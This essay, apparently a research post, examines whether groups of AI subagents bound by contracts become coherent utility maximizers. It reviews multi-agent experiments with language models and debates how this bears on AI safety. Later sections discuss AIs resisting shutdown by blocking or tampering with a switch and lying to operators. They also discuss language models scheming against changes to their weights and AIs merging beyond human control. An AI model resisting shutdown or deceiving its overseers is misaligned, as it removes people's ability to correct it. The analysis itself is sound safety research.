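Now suppose the contract had set a price of $11 for the part in an event that covers two cases. In one, the part costs $6 and is worth $10. In the other, it costs $12 and is worth $16. Neither case has occurred, but both parties use the clause as a precedent. The part now costs $34 more than in the cheap case, and half of the additional gain from trade is $3, so the seller feels entitled to $11 + $34 + $3 = $48. The buyer makes the same calculation from the expensive case and arrives at $42. If they settle on $45, each feels cheated out of $3. Any other contract price would have left them at least $5 apart.

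So adding a clause for one event can make it harder to deal with another. The clause is still worth having if the event it covers is likely enough, or if the two would have disagreed strongly about a fair split anyway. Resentment is a human trait that subagents may not have, but subagents that treat past terms as precedents could still have the same argument over $42 and $48, and spend time or computing power on it.

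### Agreeing on how to decide

Ngo thinks these gaps are a reason to model the group differently. Once Alice and Bob merge into an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, nothing in that agent separately protects either one's interests. He thinks this makes merging very risky when they can't consider every possibility in advance, which is always the case in practice. In his alternative, coalitional agency, the subagents keep their own goals and bargain over decision procedures rather than outcomes, looking for procedures that are incentive-compatible.

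An example shows how much the procedure matters. Alice is choosing where the couple will live, and Bob is choosing whether to buy a car. A house in the country with a car is worth 8 to her and 6 to him. A flat in the city without a car is worth 6 to her and 8 to him. The other two combinations are worth 2 to each of them. If Alice controlled all the money, she could also choose the country house and a horse, which would be worth 10 to her and 1 to Bob.

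| Procedure | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Each chooses at random, without asking the other | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Alice makes both decisions to suit herself | 10 | 1 |
| A coin toss picks who chooses first, and the other chooses second | 7 | 7 |
| They build an agent that weights them equally and breaks ties with a coin toss | 7 | 7 |

Bob would rather accept badly matched decisions than let Alice make both. She could promise to choose the house and car, which would give him 6, but once she was in charge she would prefer the horse. Taking turns avoids this. If Alice chooses the country, Bob does best to buy a car, and if he has decided against a car, she does best to choose the city. They do as well as the merged agent would, and neither has to trust the other with both decisions.

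John and David can't reach pepperoni by taking turns, because David would rather stop once they have anchovy. In cases like this, a procedure that relies on each subagent's own choices leaves the group short of the Pareto frontier.

A reader of Ngo's post objected that two AIs wouldn't accept a merger that left them short of the Pareto frontier, because another merger would be better for both. They would only have to bargain over which point on the frontier to aim for. The mergers that reach the frontier produce an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, perhaps after an initial coin toss.

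Ngo replied that he has in mind agents that can merge only by combining the agents that already exist, asking them for decisions in some arrangement. Merging this way often can't produce a fully consistent agent without giving one agent more power than the others will accept. He concluded that in this setting we need a standard of rationality other than Pareto efficiency.

As with paperwork costs, a better merger that nobody can build doesn't make the group's actual procedure a dominated strategy. But this reply makes Ngo's case depend on what the agents can build. If two AIs can read each other's goals and jointly construct a successor, the better merger becomes available and the reader's objection succeeds. Coalitional agency describes groups whose members can't do this, including most groups of people.

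Another reader worried that such groups would lose out to agents that merge easily, and that people might simplify their own goals to compete. Ngo agreed that simple goals help. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because the rulers' fairly simple interests stood in for everyone else's. If a small council were to decide how advanced AI is used, a dictator could bring a country into the arrangement in return for a seat, while a democracy would be more divided about giving its leader so much power. Ngo said he wanted the benefits of simple, readable goals without the usual drawbacks.

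He had some hope of success, because few agents want their own goals simplified, so they have a shared reason to limit this kind of competition. Another commenter thought the pressure to simplify goals might be weak. Complex goals probably add little to the resources needed for a project as large as launching space probes, and an AI could pursue the simple goal of keeping people alive and giving them back their resources later.

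## Experiments with artificial agents that trade and sign contracts

Alice, Bob, John and David are hypothetical agents who reason without mistakes. Researchers have also built software agents, let them trade in markets or sign contracts, and measured their combined gains.

### A learner made of traders

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) takes up the 1980s idea that a single learner could work as a market. A reinforcement learner finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward. Usually one program chooses all the actions, but Chang and colleagues built a learner from parts that can each do only one thing. The parts bid for the right to act. The winner acts, collects any reward, and sells the new situation to whichever part wins the next auction.

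Suppose a robot has to open a door and then walk to a goal worth 10, and each step of delay reduces the value by 10%. Once the door is open, the part that walks will bid up to 10. While the door is closed, the part that opens it will bid up to 9, because it can sell an open door for 10 one step later. A part that would waste the turn can bid only 8.1, so it loses. The prices pass the value of the goal back to the parts that make it reachable.

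The winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidders have no reason to misstate their valuations. But the seller receives the highest bid, so a part could bid 100 for a turn worth 10, pay much less, and mislead every part before it. Chang and colleagues prevent such inflated bids by giving each part an identical copy. The two bid the same amount, so the buyer pays what the seller receives.

They prove that it is then a Nash equilibrium for each part to bid the true long-run value of its action, meaning that no part gains by changing only its own bid. In this equilibrium, the part with the best action bids highest, so the whole learner behaves optimally. Worse equilibria are possible, particularly without copies. If one part values a turn at 1 and bids 100, another that values it at 2 does best not to outbid it.

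Learners without copies failed to find the best policy in a test where the only reward was at the far end of a row of positions. In another test, the reward moved from a green goal to a blue one, and the market adapted faster than a single program choosing among the same skills. In a third, a market learned to rotate and shift distorted images of digits until a classifier could identify them, and earned an average reward of 0.933 out of 1.

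All the money in these markets comes from one reward that the designers chose. The parts differ in what they can do, but they don't have conflicting preferences. So the experiments show that trade can coordinate the parts of a system that already has a single objective, but they do not show whether trade can create a single objective in a system that lacks one.

### Contracts between learners

In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), each learning agent has its own reward. One agent proposes transfers of reward that depend on what the agents do, and any other agent can veto. If none does, the software makes the transfers automatically, so no agent can break the contract.

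In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each. A lone defector gets 0 and leaves the other with −3. If the agents sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5, a lone defector and a lone cooperator each end up with −1.5, so cooperating is better whatever the other does. Both agents then cooperate and get −1 instead of −2.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that with such contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats has the highest possible total reward. This requires that the agents observe everything, that the contracts can attach large enough payments to any action in any situation, and that only one agent proposes contracts. The proposer can keep the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could demand a signing fee of almost 1, leaving itself with nearly 0 and the other agent with barely more than −2. If several agents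 can propose contracts, the result may fail, because an agent can steer events to improve what it would get by rejecting another agent's offer.

Under these conditions, the group maximizes the equally weighted sum of the agents' rewards in every game. But in this set-up, an agent that gives up one unit of reward gives the recipient exactly one unit, so the rewards have a common unit that utilities normally lack.

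The experiments used groups of two, four and eight learning agents in five games. In one, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and the agents can pay whoever cleans it. In another, an ambulance pays the cars ahead to let it through. In an eight-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, the total reward is 8 if all defect and 64 if all cooperate. The agents with contracts reached the optimum in this game.

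In the three more complex games, agents with contracts nearly always did better than agents trained separately, and usually at least as well as a single controller trained to maximize their total reward. To get these results, the agents first had to practise under random contracts. The exception was a two-agent game with plenty of apples for both, so the agents had little conflict to resolve. The agents didn't have to invent a useful contract, because the researchers designed the contracts and left them to choose one number, such as the payment for each piece of waste.

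### Language models that write their own terms

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off than cooperation. The models were told to maximize their own points, and they made more than 50,000 decisions. In the contract condition, each player proposed a set of payments, the players voted, and the winning proposal took effect if they all accepted it.

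The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score well gradually replace those that score badly.

| Condition | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| One game, no help | 7% | 2% |
| New partners each round, with records of past play | 23–32% | not measured |
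| The same partners for many rounds | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Enforceable payments | 80% | almost 100% |

Contracts did best in the mixed population, but the gains varied by model. On the same scale, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the cooperative payoff and Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. In a game where players contribute to a shared fund, 94% of the proposed contracts made full cooperation a safe choice for everyone. In a game where one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns, most models' proposals did so only half to two-thirds of the time. Because the players voted, one good proposal was often enough. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that contracts can support cooperation in equilibrium, but these games always have another equilibrium in which everyone rejects the contract and defects.

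*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests agreements that take longer to carry out. Two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue tiles, and moving onto a tile uses up a chip of its color. One player has red chips and the other has blue, so they often need each other's help. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns 5.

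Without a contract, the players could promise to pay for each other's later moves. The six models broke 32% of these promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the small model Qwen-3-30B. In the main contract condition, the players agreed on particular tiles and the software made the payments. Their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Wyse and colleagues used 80 boards, but most models played each board only once per condition.

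How the players recorded the agreement made a large difference. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% when the contract was a list of tiles, and 46% when the contract was the conversation itself and another model decided which moves it covered. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of tiles, on average slightly too few to reach the goal. But players with the conversational contract made fewer additional trades, and when they refused one, they nearly always cited the contract. An incomplete contract can therefore be worse than none if the parties treat it as complete.

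On other boards, where one player could finish alone, the list of tiles raised the weaker player's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. The stronger player could have gained too. For example, suppose the stronger player can score 70 alone, and the weaker player needs one of its chips to finish. If the stronger player hands over the chip in return for 10 points, it ends up with 75 and the weaker player gets 65 instead of 0. Wentworth and Lorell's argument predicts contracts that benefit every member, but the stronger players often failed to ask for a share of the gain.

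### Bad deals and broken promises

The players in these two studies knew the payoffs. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) hid each side's valuation from the other. Five models from 2025 conducted 15,000 negotiations over 600 product listings. Both sides could gain from a trade on 400 of the listings, but not on the other 200.

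Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that even perfect bargainers will miss some mutually beneficial deals, and the strongest models did. But models also accepted deals that left them worse off, which a rational trader would never do. The most successful model, which opened with an extreme price and conceded gradually, got the largest share of the gains and the most deals. Buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share and the fewest deals. An extreme opening price is less risky here than in a single round of sealed bids because the parties have up to ten rounds to move closer.

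Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models. After learning to imitate successful negotiations, the models roughly doubled their share of the gains but reached fewer deals. Further training by trial and error brought the number of deals back up but undid part of the increase in their share. This second stage gave the same reward for sensibly refusing a deal as for accepting a bad one.

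More recent models also agree too readily. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol by having them negotiate multi-week supply contracts. They agreed in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts would leave one party worse off than no deal, even if both tried to comply. Most of the harm came from environments where prices and losses in transit were very unpredictable. In one of these, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. The models rarely added clauses for shortages unless told to, and a simple program that conceded on a fixed schedule negotiated better contracts.

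Nobody enforced these contracts. Sajja and colleagues tested separately whether the models would keep a contract, by giving them ready-made ones and a partner that kept its side of the deal as long as they kept theirs. The models still broke between 16% and 90% of the contracts, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the most as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment once it had all the goods. A self-interested customer has an incentive to do this when no future dealings are at stake. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't reduce breaches. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or reminding them of future dealings, cut the rate to between 3% and 13%, though the models usually earned less. The study had no condition with enforcement, so it can't show how much enforcement would have helped.

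Another experiment tests the problem Alice had with her sauce. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses an option contract, which fixes a price in advance. When the agents could renegotiate, the option didn't protect the investment, although the same kind of option had raised investment among people. An option that ruled out renegotiation protected the investment in every game, as long as the price was in the right range. For Alice, the price would have to be above both the $6 she spends and what ketchup is worth to Bob, but below the $10 the sauce is worth. This supports Tirole's point that renegotiation can undo a contract that would otherwise work.

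Difficulty finding a partner can also limit the gains. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents shopping on behalf of consumers came close to the highest possible total gain when their search tool worked perfectly.

### Would one set of weights fit?

Simulations like these can produce precise figures that mean little. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) includes a case study of a market safeguard whose apparent success depended largely on the software around the models. Changing the sellers' incentives also had no consistent effect on their profits, so it was unclear whether the sellers were pursuing profit.

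Even a reliable joint score measures only efficiency. In the investment game from *CoopEval*, each player gets 10 if the second player shares the returns. If the second player keeps everything, the first gets 0 and the second gets 20. The total is 20 either way, so a group could switch between these outcomes from one game to the next without changing its score.

In a bargaining task from *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent values a unit of A at 2 and a unit of B at 1, and the second has the opposite values. Splitting both goods evenly gives a total value of 300, while giving each agent all of its favorite good gives 400. If the agents' weights add up to 1, the second division maximizes the weighted sum of their values for any weight on the first agent between 1/3 and 2/3, so an observer can infer very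 little about the group's weights from one efficient deal.

A more informative test would use a series of choices in which one agent's gain costs the other something, at different rates. The experimenter would assign the utilities and prevent side payments, since payments could make the group maximize the simple total. For example, the agents might consider four changes:

| Change | Agent 1 gains | Agent 2 loses | A weighted sum favors it if agent 1's weight is above | Effect on the total |
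|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | +6 |
| Q | 6 | 4 | 0.4 | +2 |
| R | 4 | 6 | 0.6 | −2 |
| S | 2 | 8 | 0.8 | −6 |

A group with a fixed weight accepts the changes down to some row and rejects the rest. Suppose a group accepts P and R but rejects Q. No fixed weight fits these choices, and each agent would be 2 better off with Q in place of R. Yet this group raises joint reward by 4, while a group that always favors agent 1 would accept all four changes and leave joint reward unchanged. The inconsistent group would therefore score higher on joint reward than the consistent one.

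The experimenter should also vary what happens if the agents don't agree. Suppose R and S are already in force, and P and Q are not. Agents with vetoes will leave everything as it is, because each change on its own would hurt one of them. No fixed weight fits that result. If they can sign one contract covering all four choices, they can adopt P and Q, cancel R and S, and each gain 8. The weight they settle on may depend on where they started, but it should fit all the choices in the set.

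Four choices are too few, because a group deciding by coin toss would fit some weight 5 times in 16. With ten choices at different rates, it would do so only 11 times in 1,024. Adding gambles would test whether the group maximizes expected utility. A group that does should, for example, give the same answer to a change as to an even chance of a change twice as large.

The experimenter could then estimate the weight from half of the choices and use it to predict the other half, both for agents with an enforceable contract and for agents without one. If the predictions succeed only for agents with the contract, that would be direct evidence for Wentworth and Lorell's claim. A harder test would add choices the agents hadn't foreseen when they signed.

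## What follows for the claim that advanced AI must be coherent

Some AI safety researchers argue that an advanced AI will act as an expected-utility maximizer, because any other way of choosing would leave it worse off by its own standards. *There are no coherence theorems* traces the argument to a 2007 paper in which Steve Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. People who make the argument usually add that such an AI will seek power and resources, and resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals.

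With the debate about contracts included, the argument goes like this:

- A sufficiently capable system doesn't pass up sure gains.
- A system with preference gaps does pass them up.
- The system can fill its gaps, or something outside it can.
- So the system ends up as an expected-utility maximizer.

### How well each step holds up

Soares supports the claim about sure gains with a thought experiment in which the members of a group are all as clever as you and badly want more goods. If you can easily point out a gain they are missing, he expects them to find some way to get it.

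Today's AI systems fall short of this. In the contract experiments, language models signed agreements that left one of them worse off than no deal. Soares is predicting what much more capable systems will do, so these results don't refute him. But greater capability doesn't remove every obstacle. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies even to perfect bargainers if they have private information. And if making a contract would use up more than the contract gains, a group can keep the gaps in its preferences without missing any benefit it could have had.

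Thornley rejects the claim that preference gaps lead to missed gains. An agent that plans ahead can follow the Caprice Rule and take every sure gain while keeping its preference gaps. He thinks Omohundro missed this because Omohundro ignored completeness and so assumed that any preferences without cycles form a full ranking. But Thornley's reply works better for a single agent than for a group. David would still rather stop at anchovy, so he and John need a contract to reach pepperoni.

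Subagents can fill the gaps in their joint preferences if they can write and enforce a contract, but this only gives them a ranking of the pizzas. To maximize expected utility, they also have to rank gambles consistently, which they can do by applying the same weights to every choice. If they disagree about the facts, an efficient contract doesn't give the group a single set of beliefs.

Wentworth accepted Soares's point about contracts, but he thinks most systems that exist now, including bacteria, financial markets and people, are hard to drain of resources but often miss gains. He would bet that this weaker standard describes most humans better than expected-utility maximization does, and he thinks learning what humans value requires describing humans accurately. Soares accepts this description of today's systems but doubts that it matters much for making AI safe.

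### Reflection

A system might notice gaps in its preferences and decide to fill them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that coherence arguments don't show that advanced AI must satisfy the axioms. They do suggest some pressure in that direction, at least on an AI that already has goals to some degree.

An agent with cyclic preferences has no clear reason to change them. The new hire who paid the dean $60 to end up with his original contract lost money, but he liked every swap, so we can't tell from his own preferences whether anything went wrong.

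An agent with preference gaps has missed out if it ends up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni. But if it can foresee this, it can plan its trades to avoid it without filling the gaps.

Some philosophers object that sticking to a plan is irrational, because past choices shouldn't affect which of two options an agent prefers now. Thornley answers that the AI argument is about what advanced systems will do, not what rationality requires of them. A machine can make a plan and stick to it even if doing so is irrational.

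### Training

A training process could also fill the gaps, as *Why Not Subagents?* suggests for short-sighted agents.

Thornley hopes to preserve some gaps in agents' preferences but acknowledges that ordinary reinforcement learning works against them. In the standard setup, the agent always knows what situation it is in, and at least one of the best policies always makes the same choice in the same situation. An agent trained until it performs as well as possible may therefore stop choosing at random. Under Thornley's behavioral definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and has no preference if it would choose between them at random. An agent that always makes the same choice therefore has complete preferences.

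This route doesn't require the agent to notice a missed gain or want to change. But it depends on what the developers reward, so we can't conclude from it that every advanced AI will become coherent. Developers who want an agent to keep choosing at random can train it differently.

### Competition

Rivals put pressure on a system to change even if it doesn't want to. In his dialogue with Soares, Wentworth said systems with valuable resources have an obvious competitive reason to avoid money pumps, because others would otherwise take those resources. He saw no equally strong reason for them to take every available gain.

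Slower growth could be such a reason. If two groups start at the same size and one grows 1% more per period because it takes gains the other misses, it will be about 2.7 times as large as the other after a hundred periods. The advantage disappears if finding and securing those gains uses up the extra 1%.

Wei Dai considers a different kind of competition in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. He argues that AIs will probably coordinate far more easily than humans, for example by combining their utility functions and merging into one agent. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that AIs would use the same laws among themselves as with humans, and so respect human property. Dai replies that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. He also warns that an AI which lets people shut it down or change it apparently couldn't merge with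 one that doesn't, so this safety feature would be a handicap if merging is a large competitive advantage.

Dai later raised a related worry with Ngo. If expected-utility maximizers merge easily, other agents, including humans, have an incentive to become maximizers, either to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it. They may make this change before they understand what their utility functions should be.

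Ngo replied that readable goals matter more for merging than the form of agency. A neural network could maximize expected utility without anyone being able to tell what it was maximizing. As an example of an agent with readable goals that doesn't maximize expected utility, he suggested one that wants money but dislikes risk. A reader pointed out that such agents are often expected-utility maximizers. For example, an agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth prefers a sure $100 to an even chance of $50 or $150.

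A better example is a bank that chooses the plan with the highest average profit among those with at most a 5% chance of bankruptcy. It prefers a sure $1 million to a gamble that averages $10 million but has a 10% chance of bankrupting it. Suppose each option is replaced by a coin flip between that option and a sure $1 million. The first option is still a sure $1 million, but the second now averages $5.5 million with a 5% chance of bankruptcy, so the bank chooses the second. This reversal violates independence, even though the bank's rule is easy to read and understand.

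A defender of Dai's worry can answer that AIs whose goals are easy to separate from the rest of their code might be nearly as intelligent as other AIs, and would then win because they can merge. This pressure would favor readable goals, but it would favor maximizers only if readable goals tend to take the form of a utility function.

The ability to merge could be a reason to expect that advanced AIs won't be expected-utility maximizers. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, pointed out that two rational AIs may refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an "irrational" one. In his example, a paperclip AI and a staple AI could agree to a coin toss that uses up resources, though no AI maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities would choose it. He concluded that we shouldn't expect standard decision theory to constrain AIs.

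An agent might also change its utility function to get better deals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI could do this to become better at cooperating, bargaining, making promises and threats, or resisting blackmail. The change would affect how others treat the AI only if they could at least partly observe its utility function. Such an AI might maximize expected utility at any moment, but competition would keep changing the function it maximizes.

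### Is a maximizer the only thing a mind can become?

Anna Salamon asks in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* whether every mind that grew smart enough would become an agent with a fixed utility function. Language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights, as a maximizer might. Salamon considers whether they are converging on what any smart mind would do, or imitating people's predictions about AI. They might also be turning into something that resembles a maximizer only locally, as a sphere looks flat close up.

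She guesses that several simple patterns can each reinforce themselves for a while. People who think they should maximize expected utility get better at it, and people who follow another model of thinking might get better at that instead.

Salamon offers an economy as a possible example. People who care a lot about floods spend money preparing for one, so they have less influence over the economy if no flood comes. A chance of flood therefore changes what the economy does even when no flood comes, which violates independence. Still, economies have become better at getting things done over time. She took the idea from Garrabrant, and as with his couple, the violation may show up only if we compare an economy that faced the risk with one that didn't.

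She admits she has no mathematical account of how an economy protects itself from invaders, thieves or people who would corrupt its central bank. But she has no such account for a maximizer either, and a maximizer would have to stop parts of its own processor from adopting new goals.

One commenter replied that the money-pump arguments are still a good reason to be coherent, however uncertain people are about their values. He said he wouldn't pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and then another straight back, unless he really liked riding in taxis. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the exception for liking taxis matters. The arguments have force against someone who cares only about how the world ends up, but someone who also cares about how she acts can reply that she wants to keep acting that way.

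If a utility function can cover actions, then almost anything maximizes one. A robot that only twitches maximizes a function that gives 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else. Or suppose one trading program is built only to maximize profit, and a second copies the first one's trades when they are legal and otherwise does nothing. The second program also maximizes a utility function, which gives 1 for following this rule and 0 for breaking it. So even if an AI must be an expected-utility maximizer, concluding that it will grab power requires a further claim about what its utility function covers.

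Competition might support the claim that advanced AI must be coherent. Byrnes observes that, other things equal, an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also wants humans to stay in control. Salamon isn't sure that agents with a single goal will crowd out the rest. A mind that only wanted to explore one branch of mathematics might do better by creating researchers who love mathematics in general, because supervising them closely would take a lot of resources.

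### Agents that don't care when they are shut down

Thornley's plan for AI shutdown depends on the AI keeping gaps in its preferences. Earlier theorems suggest that an agent with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about when it stops. If it is indifferent between running for a short time and running for a long time, even a slight improvement to the longer option gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

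In 2025 Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent might prefer a long run that makes its user more money to an equally long run that makes less. But it has no preference between a short run and a long one, however much either is improved. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the chances of different run lengths.

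For example, suppose the agent can leave its off switch alone or spend 1 unit of utility to block it:

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Utility if shut down early | Utility if shut down later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Block the switch | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer blocks the switch. Even if its only goal is to make paperclips, Thornley's agent compares 1 with 0 and 3 with 2, and leaves the switch alone.

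To train such agents, Thornley lowers the reward when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, and prevents it from remembering its earlier choices. Suppose an agent chooses twice, earning 1 for each choice but only 0.9 if the second repeats the first length. Always choosing the same length earns 1.9 in total, while tossing a coin each time earns 1.95 on average. Thornley and his coauthors report that the method worked on simple reinforcement-learning agents.

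Critics have pointed out that an AI may not have to give anything up to resist shutdown. It could tamper with the switch when it has nothing else to do, and lying to its operators may take less effort than gathering accurate data for them. If blocking the switch didn't lower the agent's utility in the example, the agent would have no reason to prefer either choice. Worse, the switch may need repairs, and if they lower the agent's utility by 1 unit, it does better at both run lengths by letting the switch break.

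The contract argument raises a different problem. Two subagents can reproduce Thornley's pattern of preferences if one always prefers a longer run, the other always prefers a shorter run, and both prefer more money when runs are equally long. A short run, the same run with more money, and a long run then correspond to mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy. If the subagents expect chances to swap one plan for another, they can sign John and David's contract and rank the long run between the two short ones. The system will then reliably choose the long run over the short run without the extra money, so it has acquired a reason to avoid shutdown.

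*Why Not Subagents?* concludes that people who want to use preference gaps for safety must find a way around this argument. Thornley's agent may already avoid it if it is a single agent that chooses at random, with no parts that want opposite things. Such an agent can plan ahead and has nothing to gain from a contract. But the same choices could come from two subagents with strong opposite preferences, and they would have a reason to make a contract. Developers would therefore need to know what produces the random choices, as well as observe them.

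Thornley also argues that avoiding dominated strategies can turn a gap into a preference but can't reverse an existing preference. If the agent already prefers leaving the switch alone, this process won't make it block the switch. His argument doesn't rule out that later training or a merger could change the agent's preferences.

### Do language models become more coherent as they grow?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly showed each model two outcomes and asked which it preferred, allowing only the answers A and B. They also swapped the order, so a model that always answered A would appear to have no preference.

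Larger models chose more consistently, and a utility function fitted their choices better. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for preference cycles within sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of these sets formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

This is some evidence against widespread preference gaps. Suppose a model prefers A+ to A, has no preference between B and either of them, and decides each comparison with B by a separate coin toss. A quarter of the time, it will choose A over B and B over A+, which forms a cycle. So if a model handled its gaps this way, fewer than 4% of the sets could have this pattern of preferences. But a model that settled unranked pairs by a fixed habit, such as always choosing the outcome with more money, would show no cycles.

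The questions didn't let a model decline to rank two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues treat more confident choices as a sign of completeness, but a confident choice can also come from a habit. A more direct test would be to improve one outcome slightly and check whether the model's choices change. The models mainly stated preferences between descriptions, so the results may not predict what they would do when something is at stake.

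The paper also shows that developers can alter these preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the values of a citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including in situations it hadn't seen in training. So even if one version of a model has consistent preferences, the next round of training may change them.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a different kind of coherence. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes. They define incoherence as the variance divided by the total error.

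This measure can rise even as models become more accurate and less variable. Suppose a small model has a total error of 10, of which 4 is variance, and a large one has a total error of 4, of which 3 is variance. Incoherence rises from 40% to 75%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Task difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also much more incoherent than shorter ones, with similar accuracy.

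In the Qwen3 models, which go up to 32 billion parameters, incoherence fell with model size on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This extrapolates a long way from models released in 2025, especially as most of the tasks had a correct answer and didn't test the models' goals.

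The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because choosing between two short descriptions takes little reasoning, and larger models also became more coherent on Hägele and colleagues' easy questions. Hägele and colleagues' measure also doesn't detect preference gaps. A committee that always used its vetoes in the same way would have no variance, even though no utility function describes it. One of Thornley's agents would, by design, vary a lot between short and long runs.

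Developers have a practical reason to reduce this variation, since customers want reliable results on long tasks. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts lowered incoherence, as did letting models reason for longer. Developers who used Thornley's method would have to improve reliability without removing the random choice between run lengths that keeps the agent neutral about shutdown.
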